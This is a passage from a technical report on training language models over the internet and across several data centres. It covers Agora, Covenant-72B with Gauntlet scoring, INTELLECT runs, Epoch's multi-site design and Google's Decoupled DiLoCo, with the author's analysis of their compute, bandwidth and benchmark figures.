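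Avraham and colleagues tested harsher conditions on 1-billion-parameter models with four stages and up to 16 nodes in each. In one test they varied the connections until the fastest nodes processed about ten times as much text as the slowest. Nodes joined and left about 87 times each, and the loss still generally followed that of a run with equally fast nodes that stayed throughout. They then added 36 nodes with 80-millisecond delays, which made some exchanges last more than four minutes. Seven of these nodes failed repeatedly and removed themselves. Progress slowed while they were present and recovered afterwards.

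A second test deliberately made some nodes time out and others drop out partway through exchanges. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected nodes completed an average, and recovered once the faulty nodes had gone. Agora therefore makes a node shut itself down if it fails two of any three consecutive exchanges. That threshold of 85 per cent comes from a single schedule of failures on a small model, so it may be different for larger runs.

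### What the organisers still ran

Contributors could serve only the five middle stages, and the company also kept four nodes of its own in each of them:

| Part of the model | Layers | Company nodes | Contributed nodes | Combined peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | none | 4,030 trillion FLOP/s |
| Five middle stages | 4 each | 4 each | about 60 in total | 27,658 trillion FLOP/s |
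| Last stage | 6 | 16 | none | 8,061 trillion FLOP/s |

The first and last stages supplied 30 per cent of the peak computing power. If the company's nodes in the middle stages were as fast as its others, it supplied about 56 per cent in total. Its nodes also calculated every average, because a contributor leaving partway through could have spoiled the result for everyone. The company also ran the monitoring, the cloud storage for saved copies, and the gatekeeper that admitted nodes and assigned them to stages. Avraham and colleagues state that "this run was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without central control.

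Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 got in. The company capped the number of contributors partly because more copies of a stage are harder to keep in agreement. For that reason, it kept the last stage at 16 nodes, even though that stage was limiting the speed of the whole run.

No contributor held the full model, which matters to Pluralis because it wants to pay contributors from the model's future income. If anyone could download the model, nobody would need to pay for access. A participant could still collect it piece by piece by leaving and rejoining in different stages. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose preventing this by regularly multiplying the parameters on one side of a boundary between stages by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The full model behaves as before, but pieces collected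 at different times no longer work together. In their tests, repairing a mismatched model by further training took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train one from scratch. The method doesn't hide the model from an organiser that runs nodes in every stage, as Pluralis did.

### Handing out the attempts

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts is a separate job from updating the model, and it needs only the parameters, not the gradients or optimiser averages. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 512 gigabytes for training. Nodes that generate attempts don't need to communicate with one another, and they send back little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token.

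Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so the generation they take over is a quarter of the total arithmetic if the trainer uses every attempt. If chips were a tenth as efficient at generating as at training, generation would take 77 per cent of the chip time.

The harder part is sending each new version of the model to the nodes. A 64-gigabyte file takes 43 minutes at 200 megabits per second. If everyone waited for it after each update, the hardware would be idle most of the time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes keep generating with a slightly old version while the new one is on its way. The trainer corrects for the difference by weighting each token by

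r = p_new/p_old,

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give that token. Developers usually limit how much a token counts when r is far from 1, since a few extreme values could otherwise dominate the update. The correction works well only when the two versions are similar, so attempts can't be too old.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the best-known run of this type. The company Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. Outside contributors generated attempts at the problems, and the company's own machines updated the model. Relay servers passed on each new version in pieces, so nodes could start downloading before the servers had the whole file. Nodes also returned compact fingerprints of the model's internal results, which trusted machines used to check that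 an attempt came from the right model. Checking is faster than generating because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once.

The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming, and slightly worse at following instructions. The run showed that the system worked, but the starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so the run was a weak test of how much the method can improve a model. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

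Work in 2026 has reduced the amount of data sent in each update. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only about 1 per cent of a model's parameters change in each reinforcement-learning step. This is probably because most changes are so small that they are lost in rounding to 16 bits. The system sends only the parameters that changed, through a relay in each region, to clusters with different kinds of chip. With two bytes for each new value and about one for its position, an update to a 32-billion-parameter model would be roughly 1 gigabyte. That takes about 40 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, so nodes could work from much more recent copies of the model. A node that joins late or misses an update still has to download more.

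### How far each route reaches

Avraham and colleagues argue that a divided model becomes easier to train over the internet as it grows. The square-cube law supports this claim for bandwidth. A model shaped like Llama 3 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384. Suppose each layer ran on a card sustaining 100 trillion FLOP per second, with 100-fold compression and the 32-bit numbers that Agora sends. Each card would then need to upload about 54 megabits per second, which is within reach of a typical home connection. Memory would be manageable too, because Agora keeps the optimiser's data in the computer's ordinary memory and leaves only about 4 bytes per parameter on the card, or 13 gigabytes per layer.

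Speed is a bigger problem. A pipeline can have no more stages than the model has layers, unless nodes also split individual layers, which takes far more communication. This model has 126 layers, so one replica could use at most 126 such cards, and repeating Llama's training run on them would take about 96 years. Sixteen replicas, the most any stage had in Pluralis-8B, would still need six years. Training much faster would require more powerful nodes or hundreds of replicas, but hundreds of replicas are hard to keep in agreement, the same problem that raised the loss in the DiLoCo experiments.

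Models with trillions of parameters are also mixtures of experts, whose layers are much larger. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in 61 layers, or about 16 billion per layer. Even at 4 bytes per parameter, one layer takes 66 gigabytes, twice the memory of the largest gaming card. Several cards would have to share each layer and send tokens to one another's experts, adding traffic inside every layer. The published tests of subspace compression used dense models, so nobody has shown that the compression would keep this extra traffic small enough.

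The second route runs into memory limits sooner. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-gigabyte card could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because generating text needs working memory too. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so it would need at least 44 such cards. A model generates one token at a time, and each token would have to pass through every card. With a delay of 30 milliseconds per connection, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would take almost four hours. The cards could work on many attempts at once, but the results would be hours old when they reached the trainer.

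The second route is much more practical for servers with eight data-centre chips, since one or two such servers can hold even the largest open models and they hardly need to communicate. It therefore looks like the more promising way to use scattered hardware on trillion-parameter models, provided the nodes are large. But someone still has to pretrain the model and perform the updates in a central cluster.

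## What has been trained over the internet so far?

Volunteers were lending spare computing power to science long before anyone trained a language model this way. In April 2020 Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had over 700,000 volunteers, but its tasks run independently, while machines training one model must keep exchanging results. Learning@home, a 2020 design for spreading a mixture of experts over volunteers' computers, had run only in simulation. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes a real run, in which 40 volunteers with 91 devices trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, in eight days. The organisers added 16 cheap cloud chips, and the run finished 1.8 times as fast as eight V100 chips would have. The nodes used ordinary data parallelism with very large batches, and each volunteer device used about 7 gigabytes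 of traffic an hour, comparable to high-quality video streaming. This worked because sahajBERT reuses its parameters across layers and so has only about 17 million, which makes a full 32-bit gradient just 68 megabytes.

### Four larger runs

Runs with billions of parameters began in 2024. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Nodes | Who could join |
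|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s in total | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Not stated | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 16.9 contributing servers on average, each with at least eight B200s | Anyone with the hardware |
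| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributed over the run, mostly consumer cards, plus the company's own | Anyone who met the minimum requirements, up to a cap |

The details of the first two runs come from Lidin and colleagues, who give no node count for Consilience. Avraham and colleagues measured a slightly higher total for Pluralis-8B, 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B is the largest of the four runs. It used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, about 1.5 times that of GPT-3 in 2020, and an eightieth of that of Llama 3 405B.

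INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, but contributors could not yet use their own servers. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported at the time of the run that people could contribute only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, on the company's platform, for around $20 an hour.

Nous Research, a company that builds open models, trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Only participants on an approved list could join this run, although Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche as a system that lets anyone take part. The nodes used a method called DeMo to exchange compressed updates after every step.

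### How Covenant-72B was trained

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, coordinated the participants through Bittensor, a blockchain on which people earn tokens for computing work. One round of training went as follows:

1. Every node started from the same parameters and trained alone for 30 inner steps, in a fixed window of 20 minutes. Each step covered 192 passages of 2,048 tokens.
2. The node compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded it to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a cloud company.
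3. A program called the validator selected up to 20 of the uploads.
4. All the nodes downloaded the selected files, averaged them and applied the same update.

Nodes communicated through Cloudflare, so they never had to connect to one another directly, which avoided trouble with firewalls. Cloudflare also gave every upload a reliable time stamp. However, the whole run depended on one cloud provider.

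Memory was tight even on these servers, because SparseLoCo keeps a buffer of unsent changes in addition to Adam's running averages. A node never uses both at once, so the software moved the buffer off the chips during the inner steps and moved Adam's averages off while the node prepared its update.

Participation was lower than planned, so the organisers needed more steps to reach their target number of tokens, and they held the learning rate level for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. After about 110,000 inner steps the loss began to level off, and they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. For the last 14.2 billion tokens they switched from web text to a better mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.

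The total of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate. Templar, the project within Covenant AI that ran the training, explains in *checkpoint one* that contributors sent only pseudo-gradients and could change their own code, so nobody could count their tokens exactly. Multiplying the 6,190 rounds before the last checkpoint by the inner steps, average number of contributors and batch size gives 1.23 trillion, which is 12 per cent higher. Templar corrects for failed uploads, which may account for the difference.

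The number of people who took part is also unclear. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 blockchain identities whose updates entered the model. They call this a lower bound because an identity can change owners, but one owner can also hold several identities. Covenant AI itself mentions only "20+ independent contributors" in its description of the model.

### Scoring updates from strangers

The validator's scoring system is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with an earlier run that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Its main measure is how much a node's contribution, Δ, lowers the loss on a sample of text, D:

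s = L(θ, D) − L(θ − cηΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model and η is the learning rate. The factor c is below 1 because a single node's update is noisier than the average of many, so a full-sized step could raise the loss even if the node had done honest work.

Calculating s takes so much computing time that the validators in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could compare only five nodes per round. The scores also vary too much between rounds for nodes tested in different rounds to be compared fairly. Gauntlet therefore uses only the ranking within each round, and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a rating for each node from many partial comparisons.

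A good rating doesn't prove that a node did its own work, since everyone can see everyone else's uploads. For this reason each node has to train on text assigned to it, and the validator calculates s on that text and on a random sample. It keeps a running record, m, of which score is higher:

m ← γm + (1 − γ) × sign(s_assigned − s_random)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record changes. A node that trains on its assigned text should usually do better on that text, so m becomes positive. A copied update has no particular connection to the text assigned to the copier, so m stays near zero.

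The validator also runs checks that need little compute on a larger group of nodes. It looks at whether each upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the node's parameters with its own to see whether the node is out of sync. Each failed check multiplies m by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut m by about two-thirds.

A node's final score is m times its rating. Payment rises with the square of the node's lead over the lowest score, so a node with twice the lead earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage someone with ten chips to combine them into one strong node instead of registering ten weak ones. Only the top scorers' contributions enter the average, all with equal weight. The first run had 15 places, and Covenant-72B had up to 20.

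Gauntlet rewards results and leaves contributors free to change their software, which encourages them to improve on the recommended training method. Agora instead uses a gatekeeper to verify a node's software before letting it in. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in Gauntlet. Some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, and a node with a good record could send one destructive update before its score falls. Rescaling each contribution limits the damage from such an update.

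The system is also partly centralised. Several validators can take part, each putting up tokens that it may lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the version Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplies the saved copies of the model and the list of nodes to include.

### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two others of similar size, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from July 2023 and K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters from the LLM360 project. This K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word refers to.

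| Model | Compute by 6ND | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
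| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. This is a respectable result for a model trained over the internet, given that it used 88 per cent of K2's training compute and 57 per cent of LLaMA-2-70B's.

Still, the baselines are old, and Meta replaced LLaMA-2-70B within nine months. The comparison is also uncontrolled, as Lidin and colleagues say, because the models differ in their data, tokenisers and training methods. For example, Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only in its final phase of training, which used better text. That phase made up the last 1.3 per cent of its tokens and raised its score from 62.5, behind both baselines, to 67.1. A developer with a single cluster could have used the same text in the same way, so this gain has little to do with where the nodes were.

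Small controlled experiments are better evidence about the training method. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 replicas with 50 inner steps. It reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary data parallelism. Based on the slope Charles and colleagues measured, SparseLoCo would need about 20 per cent more compute to make up the difference.

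However, that test sent 6.25 per cent of the entries in each exchange, four times the share that Covenant-72B sent. A 512-million-parameter model trained with Covenant's share and 16 replicas had a loss of 2.76 with 15 inner steps and 2.92 with 50, compared with 2.69 for data parallelism. Those gaps correspond to a 1.7-fold to 5-fold difference in compute. Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps, which is between those two settings. The penalty may well be smaller at 72 billion parameters, as it was for larger models with DiLoCo, but nobody has trained a matching model in a cluster to check, which Sarfi and colleagues attribute to the cost.

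The other two internet models did worse for their compute. INTELLECT-1 trailed LLaMA-2-7B on all four tests in the table, though it also had less compute. Consilience's result is harder to explain, because it had more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B, yet its MMLU score is what guessing among four answers would give. Its optimiser, DeMo, may be part of the reason, since DeMo's best loss in Sarfi and colleagues' small tests was 5 per cent higher than data parallelism's. The checkpoint Lidin and colleagues tested also came from the first run of a project that was still going, and that run may have had no final phase like Covenant's.

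Covenant AI then fine-tuned its model outside the network, on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and solved problems. The resulting chat model scored 64.7 per cent on a standard test of following instructions, against 45.5 for the chat version of K2 and 40.7 for that of LLaMA-2-70B. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks it scored 55.0, behind K2's 69.8 and LLaMA-2-70B's 63.2. Chat scores depend heavily on the fine-tuning data, so they are even weaker evidence about internet pretraining than the first set of tests.

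### Could an exchange take only 70 seconds?

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round on average, with no node exceeding 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. With 20 minutes of calculation per round, the nodes were busy for

1,200/(1,200 + 70) ≈ 94.5 per cent of the time.

These figures are inconsistent. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update takes 2.4 minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other contributors then takes just over ten minutes.

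The limits may have applied to each of a node's eight chips, although neither paper supports this reading. A node would then have had 880 megabits per second up and 4 gigabits per second down, and the exchange would have taken about 94 seconds, much closer to the reported figure. But both papers refer to nodes, and neither mentions a limit per chip. Sarfi and colleagues trace the 70 seconds to tests with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 nodes, in which "the test node" never exceeded the two limits.

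Better compression cannot close the gap either. With the most compact possible code for the positions of the selected entries, the download would still take almost seven minutes. Even if the positions took no space, downloading the 2-bit values would take 86 seconds.

Sarfi and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter model shows a similar mismatch. They measured 12 seconds per exchange, with a download speed of at most 500 megabits per second. But the test had 15 nodes, according to Lidin and colleagues, and at Covenant's level of compression the downloads alone would have taken 49 seconds.

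The nodes probably had faster connections than the papers describe, although the 70-second figure may instead leave out part of the exchange. Templar separately reported an overhead of about 6 per cent, which agrees with the 70 seconds but comes from the same team. Finishing the downloads in that time requires at least 4.3 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, where a server with eight B200s is usually kept. The utilisation of 94.5 per cent is therefore plausible for the servers that took part, but a node with the stated connection would have reached only about 62 per cent.

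This also weakens one comparison in Lidin and colleagues' paper, between the 70 seconds and INTELLECT-1's 8.3 minutes for a model a seventh of the size. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers, so each node had to upload roughly 160 gigabits per exchange, which takes 8.3 minutes at about 320 megabits per second. If Covenant's nodes had much faster connections, some of the improvement came from the network rather than from SparseLoCo.

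### How small are the nodes?

Each Covenant node was small compared with a data centre, but it sustained about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, calculated from the batch size and the 20-minute window. The whole Pluralis-8B network, including the company's own machines, averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵. Two Covenant nodes could therefore have nearly matched the roughly 100 machines training Pluralis-8B at any one time.

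The average Covenant round used the equivalent of about 135 B200s in 17 places. This is closer to a group of small data centres than to volunteer computing. The rules of the run favoured that outcome because each node had to hold the whole model, payment rewarded concentration, and at most 20 contributions could count.

Contributors are also harder to attract when nodes are expensive, because they need to earn their costs back. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, published by the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, reports that B200 prices and the value of the tokens left contributors little room to optimise their work. Their performance no longer improved as it had in earlier, smaller runs, and Covenant AI began to redesign the incentives. Besides straining the budget, this was a setback for the idea behind Gauntlet, which is supposed to produce improvement through competition.

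Pluralis-8B is a better example than Covenant of training on consumer hardware, but it used about a sixteenth as much compute, going by the measured total. Its organiser also probably supplied more than half of the computing power. No run has yet combined Covenant's scale with nodes that an ordinary household might own.

### Larger claims and newer projects

Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind in the July 2026 version of their paper, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. People sometimes cite a model with 107 billion parameters as a counterexample, but its developers used it to test DiLoCoX, a method related to DiLoCo with stronger compression. According to 0G, a decentralised-AI company that worked on DiLoCoX with China Mobile, the test used 160 A800 chips, with software slowing the connections between them to imitate links of 1 gigabit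 per second. It ran for 4,000 steps on a collection of Wikipedia articles.

DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as plain data parallelism on the same slow links. At this speed, training on a compute-optimal dataset of 2.1 trillion tokens would still take 18 years. The test was not run over the internet and was not a full training run.

At the other end of the scale, CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, has published a model with random parameters for people to train together on their own computers. Its *Crowd-v1* page gives the model's size as 657,787,392 parameters in one place and about 502 million in another. The first figure exactly matches the total calculated from the listed layer dimensions.

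At 16 bytes per parameter, training this model takes about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming cards have. Training it on the compute-optimal dataset of about 13 billion tokens would take 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a day and a half. Covenant-72B took about 9,000 times as much compute.

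## Why are large companies spreading training over several sites?

Large companies, unlike volunteers who pool their machines, can buy enough chips for a training run, but they often can't get enough electricity for them in one place. Spreading the run over several sites avoids this limit and can also let a company use older or idle chips it owns elsewhere. But more chips mean more failures, and in ordinary training a single failure can halt the whole run.

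### Not enough power in one place

If trends continue, Epoch AI projects that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and prefer smaller contracts in regions where they could find another buyer.

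Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Utilities build for peak demand, so many plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch cites an estimate that US grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year.

### Epoch's design for a 10-gigawatt run

Epoch tested whether scattered power would be enough by modelling its fibre network as a ring of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas-fired plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, the sites' 3.7 million chips would together perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

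The example model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites use ordinary data parallelism. Extrapolating from the results of Bergsma and colleagues, Epoch assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

(2 × 10¹⁵)/(1.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 million steps,

or about 4.8 seconds per step. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Data travels both ways round the ring, so each link carries about one copy of the gradient in each direction. With links of 6 million gigabits per second, an exchange takes

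(1.15 × 10¹⁵)/(6 × 10¹⁵) + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds,

where 0.024 seconds is the time a signal needs to travel round the ring. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would take less than 5 per cent longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the chips $150 billion. Getting permits to lay fibre across many states could be harder than paying for it.

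The design depends more on the batch size than on the price of fibre. With the 63-million-token batches used for DeepSeek-V3, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchanges between sites could add 80 per cent to the training time. The dataset is also speculative, at almost seven times the estimated stock of public human text. Epoch chose pretraining as a worst case and expects much of the compute to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

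Epoch still expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can get enough power. A single site is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, and can use any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch thinks spread-out clusters will become the better choice above 10 gigawatts, with each site drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

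### What companies had built by late 2026

Microsoft has the most advanced publicly known effort to link distant sites, and says it builds them far apart because of the availability of land and power. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network joining two of its largest AI data centres, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network and plans to connect more sites.

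Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network connects different generations of supercomputers and lets the company move many kinds of work between sites. Neither account names a model trained across both locations. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin site officially began operating in June 2026, seven months after Microsoft announced the link. There is good evidence that the network exists, but much less that Microsoft has used it for a single large pretraining run.

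Google's linked sites are closer together. SemiAnalysis describes two main regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. The Iowa and Nebraska region has three sites about 15 miles from one another and a fourth about 50 miles away. Epoch estimates that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings drawing 20 to 200 megawatts in total, which one site could have supplied.

Meta has concentrated on one campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in many linked buildings in New Albany, Ohio, which work as a single machine. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips. It is also preparing to work over longer distances. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents Meta's new equipment for "scale-across" networks, which join separate sites.

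Equipment makers now sell networks that link separate data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) lists Cisco and Marvell alongside Google among the companies pursuing them. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster.

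Core Automation reported the longest distance, with a run in November 2026 across clusters 9,000 miles apart. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, or 145 milliseconds there and back. That delay is too long for chips that share a single layer, but replicas that exchange updates every few seconds or minutes could work with it.

### One failure can stop every chip

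Longer links do nothing about hardware failures. In Meta's cluster, Lee and colleagues write, a problem on one server can slow or stop an entire job. While training its Muse Wonder models, Meta had one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours, and later fixes have raised this to more than 54,000. The interruptions in the Llama 3 405B run work out at one per 51,000 chip-hours, so reliability per chip has barely changed in two years while clusters have become much larger. The Llama run stopped about every three hours, but a million chips at Meta's latest rate would stop far more often:

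54,000 hours/1,000,000 chips ≈ 3.2 minutes between interruptions

Meta kept its goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, above 85 per cent during pretraining. This gets harder as interruptions become more frequent, because each recovery takes time.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's proposed solution is to let parts of the cluster carry on when others fail. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own replica and, as in Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas exchange the model in fragments. The experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged one per step, so each fragment came round every 24 steps. A synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips, keeps the shared version of the model. Each exchange has five stages:

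1. The learners keep training. After every step, each one reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for reports from at least K learners. In most experiments K was 1, so the run could continue with a single working learner.
3. The synchroniser then allows a short grace period for slower learners.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time and combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that processed more text.
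5. It applies an outer step with momentum and sends out the new fragment. The learners replace their own version with it and continue.

The grace period uses time that would otherwise be spare. An exchange may overlap with two training steps, so

spare time = 2 × step time − time to hear from K learners − time to exchange the fragment.

There are five seconds to spare if a step takes five seconds, the first reports take one second and the exchange takes four. The synchroniser uses only part of that time, so the learners never have to wait.

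Each learner's weight is

w = tokens × (tokens/steps).

If tokens are counted in millions, a learner that processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24. A learner that completes only 12 steps at the same batch size gets a weight of 12. A learner that completes all 24 steps with half-sized batches, perhaps because some of its chips have failed, gets a weight of only 6, because smaller batches give noisier updates.

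Another problem is that averaging shrinks the learners' changes. They point in almost perpendicular directions, so the average of M changes of equal length is only about 1/√M as long as each one. Douillard and colleagues therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on vision tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the model and optimiser averages from a healthy learner, and the others keep training while it catches up.

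### Simulated savings and real runs

The main results combine simulations with models that Google actually trained. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method, gives some of the figures:

| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput with 1.2 million chips | 58%, or 27% without elasticity | 88% | Simulation |
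| Bandwidth between eight data centres | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulation |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |
| Speed across four US regions | More than 20 times slower | About the same as in one data centre | Real run, 12 billion parameters |

The announcement compares 88 per cent with 27 per cent, but 58 per cent is the fairer baseline. The 27 per cent figure is for a system in which every failure stops all the chips until repairs are complete. The 58 per cent figure is for an elastic system, which drops the affected group of chips and restarts with the rest, as Google could already do for Gemini 2.5.

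The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, which is about six times Meta's rate of interruptions. A million chips as reliable as Meta's would be interrupted about as often as 150,000 simulated ones. With 150,000 simulated chips, elastic data parallelism had a goodput of 88 per cent and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners had 98 per cent. At Meta's rate, Decoupled DiLoCo would therefore provide about 11 per cent more useful training time, compared with 52 per cent more in the headline case. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different chips, but the larger gain depends on a pessimistic failure rate.

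The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, trained in one-second steps on chips that spend 95 per cent of their time calculating. The method would need four times as much bandwidth, 3.3 gigabits per second, if it sent 16-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones. In a test on a smaller model, switching to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, while switching to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

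Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo were almost as good as those trained with data parallelism. At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, their text scores were within 0.7 points, but their vision scores were 0.6 to 2.1 points lower. When Douillard and colleagues trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher on both, so the gap may not matter in long runs.

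The 12-billion-parameter run used eight learners in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. An average fragment has 500 million parameters and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at 16 bits each, short enough to send while a training step runs. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use data parallelism would have reserved faster links. The stronger result is that training ran at full speed over connections that data centres can already get.

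### Using older and idle chips

Letting learners run at different speeds also allows training to combine generations of hardware. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight learners on two kinds of Google chip. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 per cent of variation.

| Rule for the synchroniser | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
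|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then allow a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the synchroniser usually updated the model from only one learner at a time. The chips stayed busy, but the model was much worse.

A company could also borrow chips that are idle at night. A simulation of this used four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones, keeping total compute the same. With all 12, training took 62 per cent as long as with the permanent learners alone, compared with 80 per cent for data parallelism. When only a few extra chips were available, they slowed data parallelism down, because copying the model to new sites and exchanging gradients over slow links took more time than the chips saved.

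### Why thousands of small nodes are harder

Google tested at most 16 learners, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained under simulated failures scored slightly lower with 16 than with eight. If a cluster of 1.2 million chips were split among eight learners, each would have 150,000 chips and a large share of the batch. With thousands of learners, each would have a tiny share, and tiny shares sharply raised the loss in Belilovsky and colleagues' tests with AdamW.

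Epoch's design would also not work if its chips were divided among 10,000 nodes, because each node would have only about five racks. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of the 72-trillion-parameter model takes 1,150 terabytes. Microsoft gives the memory of one rack as about 14 terabytes, so a node would need more than 80 racks just to hold the model. Five racks also have network ports for only 150 terabits per second, a fortieth of the capacity of each link in the design. Even with enough ports, switches at about $5 million per site would cost more than $50 billion. Epoch notes that a run over 1,000 or more sites would need different methods.

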